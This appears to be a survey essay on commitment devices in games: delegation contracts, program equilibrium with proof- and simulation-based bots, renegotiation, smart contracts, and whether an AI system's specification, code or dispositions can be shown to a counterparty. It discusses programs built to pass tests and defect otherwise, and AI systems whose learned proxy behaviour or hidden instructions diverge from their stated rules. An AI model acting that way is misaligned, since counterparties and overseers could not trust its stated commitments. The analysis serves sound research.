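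- 3 if neither gets a false warning, which happens 90.25% of the time;
- 5 if only Row's rule gets one, which happens 4.75% of the time;
- 0 if only Column's rule gets one, which also happens 4.75% of the time;
- 1 if both get one, which happens 0.25% of the time.

Row averages about 2.95. If she uses a program that always defects, Column's rule defects 95% of the time and cooperates 5% of the time, so she averages 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2. A defector no longer benefits from Column's confidence in Row, because the rule acts on the warning no matter how implausible it is.

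Column also has no reason to switch to a rule that ignores warnings. Even if Row's reports classed a program that always cooperates as acceptable, Column would average 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, slightly less than 2.95. The follower in Bagwell's example loses by acting on a false report, but in the dilemma a player who defects because of a false warning usually gets 5 instead of 3.

The escape depends on the fixed response and has little to do with software. A program that worked out the most likely explanation for a warning would dismiss it for the same reason as the thoughtful agent. A human agent would act like the fixed rule if her contract paid her for defecting after a warning and for cooperating otherwise, regardless of what the other principal had signed. A court would then have to establish what the report contained when she acted.

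The comparison between 2.95 and 1.2 assumes that neither owner can change their program afterwards, which requires some form of enforcement. It also assumes independent errors and exact error rates, but neither matters much. If false warnings always came in pairs, two cooperative rules would still average 2.9. If *a* is the rate of false warnings and *d* is the rate at which the reports detect defectors, two cooperative rules each average 3 − *a* − *a*² and a defector averages 5 − 4*d*. With 5% false warnings, detecting just over 51% of defectors is enough to deter them.

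The comparison also assumes that the other side uses a cooperative rule. Against a program that always defects, the cooperative rule averages 0.95, while defecting gives 1, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. But an owner risks only 0.05 by using the cooperative rule, and she does better with it if she thinks there is at least a 3% chance that the other side will use it too.

A more demanding assumption is that the reports are just as reliable when the other side tries to disguise its program. Suppose Row can disguise a defecting program so that Column's report detects it only 40% of the time. Row then averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4, which is more than it gets by cooperating. A detection rate measured on ordinary defectors is therefore not enough, because Row would choose the program that is hardest to detect.

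## How do programs that read each other's code cooperate?

The fixed rules in the last section acted on a report about the other side's program. If the code is available, a program can read it directly instead. In the program game that Tennenholtz defined in 2004, Row and Column each submit a program at the same time. Each program takes the other's full text as input and outputs an action, or a probability for each action, and the owners get the resulting payoffs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither owner gains by submitting a different one. We assume for now that the submitted code is the code that runs, and discuss who guarantees this in a later section.

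The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. In *Program equilibrium* (2013), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge credit it to a 1988 article by Howard (not the Howard known for metagames). According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the simplest cooperative program already appears in a 1984 paper by McAfee.

### Cooperating only with a copy

A program can cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call this program CliqueBot in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. It is the self-referring contract *K* written as a program, and two CliqueBots form an equilibrium for the same reason that two of those contracts do.

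A program that predicts its opponent's action can easily fall into an infinite regress, because that action may depend on a prediction of the first program's action. Like *K*, CliqueBot avoids this by only comparing two finished texts.

CliqueBot needs its own text to make the comparison. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assumes that every program can read its own source code, but notes that the same results hold without this assumption. Programmers can write a program that reproduces its own text, called a quine, using the same trick as the template with a blank.

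CliqueBot is also sensitive to exact wording, like *K*. If Column's programmer adds a comment or renames a variable, the two programs no longer match, so both defect. Cooper and colleagues point out that this could easily happen if two communities each wrote their own CliqueBot.

### What copy-matching can achieve

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a combination of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if it is individually rational and the players can produce it by randomizing independently. In the proof, each program checks whether the other programs' texts are the expected ones. If they are, it plays its part in producing the chosen payoffs. Otherwise, it helps hold the deviator to the lowest payoff the other players can force on it.

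The word "independently" matters in the game between the trend setter and the copier, which Kalai and colleagues call a game with fighting options. A player who has the market alone gets 10, and two players who both stay in share a total of 4. If each program picks a style at random whenever it stays in, the average payoffs are the same as in the fight-or-relinquish game, where randomizing separately gave each player at most 3.125.

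Kalai and colleagues give 3⅛ as the largest equal payoff that Tennenholtz's equilibria allow, compared with 5 each from a joint lottery. The true maximum is slightly higher. If both players always use style A when they stay in, the copier gets 3 of the 4 they share. The trend setter can make up for this by staying in more often, 67% of the time against the copier's 59%, and each then gets about 3.14, which is still far below 5.

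Kalai and colleagues explain that the gap arises because Tennenholtz considers only owners who choose their program without randomizing. This limits the owners even though their programs can output probabilities, while the devices in the 2010 commitment theorem can output only definite actions. In the commitment theorem, players pick part of their device at random, and the two random picks together decide who gets the market. Program owners could do the same by writing a random number into each program, or by letting both programs read the same coin toss.

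One advantage of randomizing inside the program is that it keeps punishment unpredictable, as it must be in this game. The program can choose which style to punish a deviator with after reading the other program, so anyone who reads its code learns only that each style is equally likely.

### A program that looks for a proof

To cooperate with programs that have different texts, a program has to find out what they will do. One approach is to prove it. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues developed this approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), and Critch later adapted it to programs with limited resources. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use as their main example a program called DupocBot, which stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It works as follows:

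1. It reads the other program and writes down the statement "this program cooperates with me".
2. It searches through every proof of up to *k* symbols in a fixed formal system, which here is a version of ordinary arithmetic.
3. It cooperates if it finds a proof of the statement, and defects if it does not.

The system proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates if *k* is large enough for the proof.

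DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about it. Despite this circularity, both proof searches succeed because of a theorem that the logician Löb published in 1955.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then it can prove φ itself. Let φ be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. The system can prove the condition from DupocBot's code, because if there were a short enough proof of φ, DupocBot would find it and cooperate. So φ has a proof, which both programs find, and both cooperate.

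The proof of Löb's theorem uses another self-referring text:

1. Write a sentence *L* that means "if *L* has a proof, then φ is true".
2. Suppose *L* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *L* has one. Together with what *L* means, this gives a proof of φ.
3. By the condition of the theorem, φ is true if it has a proof. So if *L* has a proof, then φ is true. This is exactly what *L* means, so we have just proved *L*.
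4. Since *L* has a proof, φ is true, and the whole argument is a proof of φ.

DupocBot can only search for proofs of limited length, so it needs a version of the theorem in which the proof of φ has at most *k* symbols. Critch proved such a version for all sufficiently large *k*, assuming that the length of the argument needed to verify a proof inside the system grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues show that a much weaker bound is enough: the argument's length can grow as fast as the sixteenth power of the proof's length. They also prove that their system satisfies this bound.

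A pair of DupocBots is a program equilibrium because each owner gets 3 and could get more only by exploiting a DupocBot, which is impossible.

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default. If there were a proof that CupodBot defects against its copy, it would find the proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists.

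Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. The two programs are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped. Swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it must defect while CupodBot cooperates, which leaves CupodBot's owner with 0.

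Duclaux and colleagues also correct an example by Critch, Dennis and Russell from 2022, in which a program defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects." Critch and colleagues expected this program to cooperate with one that always cooperates. However, the statement is automatically true if the program defects. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and the program defects against every opponent. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, software that verifies every step of a formal proof, which helps because such cases are easy to get wrong.

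DupocBot also earns its owner only 3 against a program that always cooperates, when defecting would earn 5. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against an unconditional defector. If the other program searches for proofs, the second condition requires a proof that a search fails, so Bárász and colleagues let PrudentBot use a stronger formal system for that condition. Duclaux and colleagues find that when proofs have limited length, PrudentBot still exploits unconditional cooperators, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be.

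The main practical obstacle is the search, which Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge is finite but computationally impractical. They therefore work out what the programs do mathematically instead of running them. Cooper and colleagues add that if the other program is something like a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. Analysis can fail even for simple programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 where each program received its opponent's code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

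### A program that runs its opponent

Another way to find out what a program will do is to run it. If each program simply ran the other and copied the result, neither would ever finish, because Row's program would run Column's, which would run Row's, and so on. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that does one of two things:

- with a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately without running anything;
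- otherwise, it runs the other program with its own text as the input, and does whatever the other program does.

Suppose both owners submit this program with ε = 0.1. Row's program usually runs Column's, which usually runs Row's again, but each run has a 10% chance of ending the chain. The chain has nine simulations on average, and fewer than 44 in more than 99% of cases. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies its move, and so on back to the start. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and each owner gets 3. The result is the same if Column's programmer used a different programming language and set ε to 0.2.

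To see whether Row could do better, suppose she submits a different program, which cooperates with probability *q* against Column's. Row's program receives the same input in the real game and in a simulation, so it cooperates with probability *q* in both. Column's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. If each run uses fresh random numbers, Row's average payoff depends only on ε and *q*.

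| How often Row's program cooperates (*q*) | Row's payoff if ε = 0.1 | Row's payoff if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| Half the time | 2.43 | 2.95 |
| 90% of the time | 2.92 | 3.01 |
| Always | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With ε = 0.1, Row does best by always cooperating. With ε = 0.4, she still loses by always defecting, but gains a little by defecting one time in ten. Checking every *q* shows that the two programs are in equilibrium as long as ε is at most 1/3.

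Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Each simulation corresponds to an earlier round, and 1 − ε to the chance of another round. In a repeated dilemma with our payoffs, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if that chance is at least 2/3, which gives the same limit on ε. The strategy in the first section, which defects forever after a single defection, needed a chance of only 1/2. Oesterheld's program cannot reproduce that strategy, because it has access to only one earlier "round".

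The table below compares the three programs.

| Other program | CliqueBot | DupocBot, with large enough *k* | Oesterheld's program, with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A copy with a comment added | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects 90% of the time |

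Because Oesterheld's program is simple, its owner averages 0.9 instead of 1 in the last row. The same simplicity lets it handle programs that nobody can analyse, as long as it can run them.

### Simulation with more players

Cooper and colleagues show that this approach fails with three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 0.9, every simulation starts an average of 1.8 new ones. After ten levels there are more than 350 on average, and the process may never end.

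A program could instead run just one of the others, chosen at random, but then it may not be able to determine whom to punish. In one example, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 units or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing, move 3 units from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 units from player 3 to player 2. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. Player 2 can get 11 by defecting alone, but only 5 if player 3 responds by defecting and player 1 takes 3 units away. If player 1's program simulates player 2's and finds that it defects, player 2 may be the original defector or may be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection.

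Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. There are then two earlier rounds:

1. For the first round, the program runs everyone's program on the sequence starting at 0.04. These programs count no earlier rounds, so they act immediately.
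2. For the second round, it runs everyone's program on the sequence starting at 0.35. These programs count one earlier round, which they simulate in the same way.
3. It now has a history of two rounds, which shows who defected first, and it chooses its action accordingly.

The simulations always end, because each one has fewer earlier rounds than the program that started it. A program also cannot tell how many rounds come after its own, so it cannot behave well in the simulations and then defect in the real game. If player 2 always defects in the example, the others see no earlier defection 10% of the time, and player 2 gets 11. They punish the other 90% of the time, and player 2 gets 5. Player 2 averages 5.6, less than the 6 from cooperating. Any ε up to 1/6 deters player 2 from always defecting.

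Programs of this kind that share a random sequence can support every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than the individually rational minimum. They can also use the sequence as a joint coin toss, so the trend setter and the copier can get 5 each.

Without shared random numbers, the programs can support fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do, including the three-player example. But they prove that no simulation-based program can support everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows, and it is still not known exactly which outcomes are possible. The results above for proof-based programs are about the dilemma, so they don't show which payoffs such programs can reach in other games.

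### When a program learns only part of the other's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) have language models read and write the programs. Glass replaces the code with plain English that a language model interprets. A language model can misjudge a program it reads, so in effect it has only partial information about that program. A later section covers such experiments.

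Duclaux and colleagues model partial information by giving each program a belief about the other program instead of its text. The belief assigns a probability to each program the other owner may have submitted, and it depends on which one she actually submitted. They prove that cooperation is impossible if the belief reveals too little. An owner has undetectable deviations if, whatever program she has submitted, she can replace it with one that takes the action she prefers and leaves the other side's belief unchanged. If both owners can do this, program equilibria without randomization can only produce the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the dilemma means mutual defection.

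The reasoning is the same as for Katz's hidden contracts. Duclaux and colleagues give testing as an example. If Column's program has only the results of running Row's program on certain test inputs, Row can submit a program that passes the tests and defects on every other input. Testing deters this only if Row's program cannot distinguish the tests from the real game.

Duclaux and colleagues also ran computer experiments on cases between full and no information. The owners choose from a library of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and the two unconditional programs. Mutual cooperation gives each side 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other side gets −1. Transparency is the average share of a program's uncertainty about the other program's identity that its information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so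 a transparency of 0.48 means learning about 1.44 bits on average. Each program cooperates if it assigns at least a certain probability to the other program being one it would cooperate with. They call this minimum probability the program's caution.

The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium. Programs are hard to tell apart if they behave similarly in one version of the experiment, and if their code is similar in the other.

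| Caution | Lowest transparency, similarity of behaviour | Lowest transparency, similarity of code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency. The last row follows from the set-up. Without full transparency, a conditional cooperator always assigns some probability to facing the unconditional defector, so one that demands certainty will defect.

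Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every level of transparency. To see which equilibrium might emerge, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population became fully cooperative at or above the thresholds in the table, but none did below them, where most ended in mutual defection and a few kept cycling between programs. With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations became fully cooperative, and 97.5% still did when the library also included two programs that cooperate with everyone except one particular proof-based program.

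The sharp thresholds depend partly on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. The outcomes of two pairings in the library depend on the answer, and the table assumes that the relevant proofs are too long to find. Under the opposite assumption, programs still cooperate when transparency is high. But at higher levels of caution, they also cooperate in some separate ranges at low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

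The small library seems to me a more serious limitation. An owner in these experiments can only switch to one of the other seven programs, and none of them is a defector written to look like DupocBot. If Row could write a defector that led Column's program to the same belief as DupocBot does, Column's program would still cooperate and Row would gain by switching. The thresholds therefore show how much information is enough to tell eight known programs apart, but a program that an owner writes herself may be much harder to identify.

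## Who enforces the commitment, and what if its parties rewrite it?

So far we have assumed that a principal cannot change a contract after publishing it and that an owner cannot change a program after submitting it. Someone has to enforce these restrictions. Contracts are especially vulnerable because the principal and her agent can agree to change the contract without asking the player who relies on it.

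### How rewriting undoes the commitment

Suppose Row and Column have both published matching contracts, which pay each agent 1 wage unit if the two actions are the same. Before the agents act, Row privately offers her agent 2 wage units to defect. The agent gains, since she would otherwise earn 1, and the bribe costs Row only two-thousandths of a payoff unit.

Column's agent cannot see this offer. As Katz argued, secret renegotiation therefore undoes cooperation in the same way as a hidden contract.

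When players move in turn, renegotiation can destroy even a public threat. In the bargaining game from the first section, player 2 hires an agent under a public contract that rewards her for rejecting a low offer. If player 1 makes a low offer anyway, player 2 gets 1 if the agent accepts it and nothing if she rejects it. He can therefore offer her the wage she would have earned by rejecting, plus part of the 1, if she accepts. Player 2 and the agent both gain from this new deal, so player 1 has no reason to fear a rejection.

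Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, reached the same conclusion about a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract does not deter entry if the firm and the workers can renegotiate it after the competitor enters and neither has private information. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) contrasts such contracts with capital investment, which a firm cannot undo by signing another document.

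A clause that forbids renegotiation does not stop the parties from rewriting their contract, because courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses. *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025) cites a 1919 New York case in which Justice Cardozo voided one, writing that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it."

### When private information gets in the way

Renegotiation can fail if one party knows something the other does not. Suppose the firm's contract makes it pay its workers 6 if it cuts output. Cutting output after a competitor enters would gain the firm 5, so it will not cut output under the original contract. The cut would cost the workers 1 or 4, with equal probability. If the competitor enters, it gains 2 if the firm cuts output and loses 3 if the firm does not.

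If the firm knows the workers' cost, it offers them exactly that amount, they accept, and output falls. The competitor expects this and enters.

If only the workers know their cost, the firm cannot reserve a payment of 4 for those who need it, because the others would claim to need it too. The firm can offer 4, which the workers always accept, and keep 1. Or it can offer 1, which they accept half the time, for an average gain of 2, so it offers 1. Output then falls only half the time, so the competitor expects to lose 0.5 by entering and stays out.

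Dewatripont describes this kind of effect. Private information makes it harder for the firm and workers to reach a mutually beneficial agreement, which protects their commitment against outsiders.

How much a public contract commits a player when it can be renegotiated depends on the game. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies two principals who announce contracts publicly but can renegotiate them in secret, while each agent has private information about himself. Whether the announcements have any effect depends on how one agent's action changes the other's incentives and how it directly affects the rival principal. For two-stage games, *Commitment without Reputation* finds that a second mover with a public but renegotiable contract gets the best payoff that any renegotiation-proof strategy allows, given that the first mover responds optimally. That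 payoff can still be lower than what she would get with a contract she could not renegotiate.

### Making secret payments wasteful

Polo and Tedeschi show that commitments can survive without private information if secret payments lose some of their value. In their model, each principal publishes a main contract and can then offer her agent a secret side contract. A payment under the side contract costs the principal slightly more than the same payment under the main one, perhaps because she has to finance it on worse terms or pay in favours instead of money.

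In the dilemma, suppose Row's main contract makes her agent pay her a fine of *F* for defecting against a cooperator. To persuade the agent to defect, Row has to give back at least *F*. If each unit she gives back costs her 1.1 units, she gains 2 from the exploitation, collects *F* and spends at least 1.1*F*, so rewriting is unprofitable if *F* is more than 20. If secrecy adds only 1% to the cost of a payment, the fine has to be more than 200.

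The agent never pays this fine if the commitment works, but she must be able to pay it. That is demanding, since mutual cooperation is worth only 3 to Row. It also means the contract can no longer rely on wages a thousand times smaller than the principals' payoffs.

Polo and Tedeschi's theorem concerns actions on a continuous scale, where the shape of the contract matters too. In the duopoly, suppose each firm has agreed to produce 7.5, but firm 1 secretly produces *x* more. Firm 2 does not react, so firm 1's profit rises by 7.5*x* − *x*². If the manager's pay is a smooth function that peaks at 7.5, a small increase in output costs him an amount proportional to *x*². When *x* is small, this is much less than the firm gains, so the owner can always afford to compensate him for some increase.

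Polo and Tedeschi prove that smooth contracts survive renegotiation only at isolated outcomes. If agents care only about pay, these are the equilibrium outcomes of the game without delegation.

The solution is to put a kink in the contract, so that the manager's pay falls sharply from the first extra unit. If 10% of a secret payment is wasted, a fall of 75 per unit is enough, because the owner would lose 7.5 per unit to waste when secretly compensating the manager. With kinked contracts, every outcome covered by the paper's folk theorem survives renegotiation, however small the percentage wasted.

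A fixed cost of secrecy protects fewer outcomes, but even a small one can help. If both firms are supposed to produce *q*, an owner who secretly switches to the best reply gains 2.25(10 − *q*)². The table shows how much cooperation a fixed cost can protect if the manager needs almost no compensation.

| Fixed cost of a secret deal | Lowest output per firm that survives | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
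| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 9.33 | 105.8 |
| 5 | 8.51 | 110.5 |
| 14.1 | 7.5 | 112.5 |

A cost of 1 preserves almost half of the possible gain from cooperation, because the temptation to cheat is small when the firms cooperate only a little. The dilemma has no intermediate level of cooperation, so a fixed cost below 2 has no effect there.

Attar and colleagues make renegotiation less attractive to the principal in another way. In their model with one principal and one agent, the original contract lets the agent report privately that the principal has proposed new terms. The mechanism then tosses a coin, shows the result only to her, and either improves or worsens her original terms by the same amount of utility. She accepts the principal's proposal if the coin went against her and otherwise keeps the improved terms, which lower the principal's payoff.

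This deters renegotiation because the agent dislikes risk, so raising her utility costs the principal more than lowering it by the same amount saves. It is also compatible with the law, since the doctrine of duress protects her right to seek advice before she signs new terms. But it would not deter renegotiation in the dilemma if Row's agent were indifferent to risk. The extra pay after one result of the coin toss would cancel the saving after the other, and Row would still gain 2 half the time.

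### Renegotiating in public

Renegotiation can even support cooperation if the other side sees the result in time to respond. In Merzoni's duopoly model, the owners publish their managers' contracts, and one round of renegotiation follows before the managers choose output. The final contracts are also public. Either manager can force a renegotiation by threatening to quit, and does so if he expects to earn less than he could elsewhere.

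In the numerical example, suppose each contract requires the manager to maximise revenue minus 1.75 times cost. Both managers then produce 7.5, and each firm earns 112.5. A fixed payment makes each manager's total pay equal to what he could earn elsewhere.

If nobody could renegotiate, an owner could exploit these contracts by changing only her own manager's contract so that he produces 18.75. The rival's manager would cut output to 1.875, so her firm would earn about 176 and the rival 18. But the change also reduces the rival manager's pay below what he could earn elsewhere, so he threatens to quit. Both firms then renegotiate and end up in Fershtman and Judd's equilibrium, where each earns 72, which means the owner does not gain by deviating.

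Merzoni assumes that one manager's threat reopens the contracts at both firms. This is a strong assumption, but the example does not depend on it. If only the rival could revise its contract, an owner who deviated would earn at most 75 with contracts of this kind, still much less than 112.5. The more important assumption is that nobody can make another change after the rival has responded.

If the managers' effort costs nothing, every equal pair of outputs from 7.5 to 12 can occur in equilibrium in Merzoni's model, so joint profit maximisation is only one possibility. Merzoni considers it a natural focal point because it is the only symmetric outcome that is efficient for the owners. He adds that owners could make their final contracts visible by requiring shareholders to ratify them or depositing them in public records.

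### A court or a machine

A self-executing program removes the agent who might accept a bribe, but after showing Column a cooperative program, Row would still like to run one that defects. If the program runs on her own computer, she can replace it without anyone's consent. In that respect, the program is a weaker commitment than a contract with an agent, who could refuse to renegotiate.

Program equilibrium avoids this problem by assuming that the submitted code is the code that runs. In practice, the players have to trust whoever controls the machine. Row would pay up to 2 to swap her cooperative program for one that defects at the last moment, so an operator who might take a bribe must stand to lose more than that by taking it. Column must also trust the operator to keep Row from breaking into the machine. With a contract, the players have to trust a court to enforce the terms and an agent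 not to make a secret deal.

The court has to establish more facts than the machine's operator does. To enforce an incentive contract, it needs to know whether the agents received the agreed wages and what both of them did, or at least have a reasonably accurate report of their actions. To rule out renegotiation, it would also have to detect payments that the principal and agent have good reason to hide. With a program, the players only have to verify its text and be sure that the text determines the action. But this is enough only if the machine can carry out the action itself, such as transferring money or submitting a bid. If the program only sends a factory an order for 7.5 units, someone still has to check what the factory produces.

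A program also follows its instructions without a wage, which avoids the earlier problem of an agent who is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Wages remain useful when the action requires human effort, and fines are useful when an owner can act outside the program. In the dilemma, a program could hold a deposit from Row and destroy it if she defects against a cooperator. A deposit of slightly more than 2 is enough to remove her gain. The fine in a contract with her agent had to be ten times as large when secret payments lost 10% of their value, because Row received the fine and could return most of it to the agent. If the deposit went to an outsider rather than being destroyed, Row could try to negotiate its return, like the seller in Schelling's example who pays the third party to release the buyer from his bet.

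Courts can handle unexpected events better than programs can. If a supplier's bankruptcy made mutual cooperation harmful to both principals, a court might interpret the contract in light of what they intended, but a program would follow its text unless someone could change it. An operator with the power to make emergency changes could also help one principal cheat. A safer rule is to allow changes only if both Row and Column agree, since neither will agree to be exploited. A delegation contract could include the same rule, if the law let Column enforce it.

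The law may also prohibit the agreement itself. Fershtman and Judd note that paying a manager to raise a competitor's profits could be illegal, and that a court would be unlikely to enforce such a contract. A program could carry it out anyway, but the owners might still face penalties. A contract that looks legal may still support collusion. Merzoni points out that the contracts in his cooperative equilibrium reward managers for higher profits, so competition authorities may find them hard to recognise as anti-competitive.

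### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Like an observable contract, it is public and can hold money for its parties. It also executes automatically and is out of its creator's control once deployed, like a submitted program.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) treats a smart contract as a way to delete some of a player's future moves. Choosing a contract then becomes the first move in a larger game. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example in which player 2 can keep a coin or give it to player 1. Player 1 can then start a nuclear war, which is the worst outcome for both. Without contracts, the threat of war is not credible, so player 2 keeps the coin. If player 1 first deploys a contract that starts the war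 unless she receives the coin, player 2 hands it over.

When both players deploy contracts, the order of deployment matters. The player who commits first can make her contract depend on the one the other player deploys later, so she can bring about any outcome that the other player prefers to some punishment she can commit to. This resembles Howard's hierarchy of reactions, and the order of deployment determines who is on the higher level.

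If Row commits first in the dilemma, she can make the conditional promise from the first section with a contract that cooperates only if Column deploys one that always cooperates. Column then does best to comply. Row's contract, like the contract *K*, can avoid analysing unfamiliar code by accepting only one exact text.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach consider only definite actions. If Row's contract can also randomise, she can get more than 3. For example, it could cooperate slightly more than a third of the time if Column's contract always cooperates, and always defect if it doesn't. Column complies because that gives it slightly more than 1, and Row gets almost 4.33. Each player would therefore want to commit first, an advantage neither has in the simultaneous program game.

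Commitments can also disrupt a game that worked well without them. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting the players commit, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The dilemma is not resilient, which is why commitments can help there. Resilience is desirable in a mechanism that already works as intended.

They compare two smart contracts for trading an item. In the first, the seller publishes a digital fingerprint of the item, and both parties leave a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the item with the fingerprint. If the buyer values the item at 100, the price is 60 and each deposit is 30, the buyer gains 40 in an ordinary sale. But the seller could first deploy another contract that delivers the real item only if the buyer has committed to disputing it. The buyer would then lose the dispute and the deposit,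 because the real item matches the fingerprint. A buyer who cares only about the payoff would still make that commitment, since it yields a gain of 10, compared with 0 if the seller delivered the wrong item.

The seller receives the same amount either way, so Landis and Schwartzbach have to assume that the seller prefers to harm the buyer when it costs nothing. A deposit of more than 40 would prevent the attack in this example. But in the full mechanism, the seller can also submit garbage, and the attack works whatever the size of the deposit.

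The second mechanism refers disputes to an outside judge who is wrong less than half the time. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that it is resilient for suitable deposits. A seller who forces a false dispute risks losing it through the judge's mistake, so the attack no longer benefits the seller. This makes the second mechanism safer than the first, which is fully automatic.

Checking for resilience is difficult in general. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for two-contract games in which the players see every move, but show that finding the equilibrium is computationally intractable if the number of contracts is unlimited. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) finds that even a simple market with one impatient buyer and two or more vendors is not resilient.

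Attar and colleagues point out that the parties to a smart contract can in effect renegotiate it without changing its code if it relies on outside accounts to make its payments, because they can empty those accounts. They could prevent this by locking up enough money at the start to cover every possible payment, including those made only after a deviation. But the money would be unavailable for the whole life of the contract, and Attar and colleagues expect the cost to be prohibitive in most cases.

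The players also have to trust that the blockchain will keep running according to its rules. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) studies Ethereum, a blockchain that supports smart contracts, and finds that some of the people who help run it could gain by departing from its rules if participants can make conditional commitments. Commitments can therefore be used to attack the system that enforces them. These attacks assume that the attacker commits first, and it is not known what would happen if everyone could commit.

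### When each kind of enforcement is stronger

Outside enforcement is stronger when the agents act in the physical world, their work requires judgement, or circumstances are likely to change. It needs a court that can establish what the agents did, and some obstacle to secret renegotiation, such as a cost of hiding payments. Publishing the contract adds little if a bribe is cheap and easy to hide.

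Self-executing code is stronger when the machine can perform the whole action, the conditions are simple enough to check in advance, and neither owner can influence the operator. It is particularly useful when the players do not share a court or a court would be too slow. But if Row controls the machine, Column has little more than Row's word that she will run the program she has shown.

Courts and code can also work together. A court could hold an operator liable for running the wrong program, which is easier to prove than a secret bribe if the operator has to keep records. Code could hold the deposit that supports an ordinary contract, while an outside judge decides whether the agent has complied. Combining them reduces how much the players have to trust any one party, though the judge and the operator could still collude.

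## Can an AI system's objectives or code be shown to a counterparty?

Suppose Row's agent is an AI system. Before the game, Column needs to know that Row's system will cooperate with a system that cooperates with it and defect against any other. If Row's system cooperated with everyone, Column would exploit it.

Row could show Column three things about its AI system. The specification is what the system is supposed to do, as set out in its instructions, published principles or training objective. The artefact is the code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that actually run. The disposition is what the system will do in this game, against this opponent. Column cares about the disposition, but the specification and the artefact are much easier to show.

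If Row delegates to a human agent, publishing the contract gives Column most of what it needs to predict what the agent will do, because the agent wants the wage and so has a reason to do what the contract rewards. An AI system collects no wage, so if Row publishes the system's instructions, Column still doesn't know whether the system will follow them.

### From specification to disposition

Suppose Row publishes the rule "cooperate with any system that would cooperate with you" and trains her system on 10,000 practice games, with a reward for each correct choice. A system that learns the rule earns every reward. But if the cooperators in those games happened to be the systems with friendly comments in their code, a system that cooperates whenever it finds such comments also earns every reward. Row could honestly believe that her system follows the rule and truthfully prove that she used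 this training objective, and Column could still get 0.

Giving Column the artefact does not establish how the system will behave either. A large model consists of billions of numbers, and as an earlier section noted, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. Column can run the system, but only on inputs that Column thinks to try. The same model may also act differently under a different hidden instruction, so the artefact has to include the instructions and any software that feeds the model its input.

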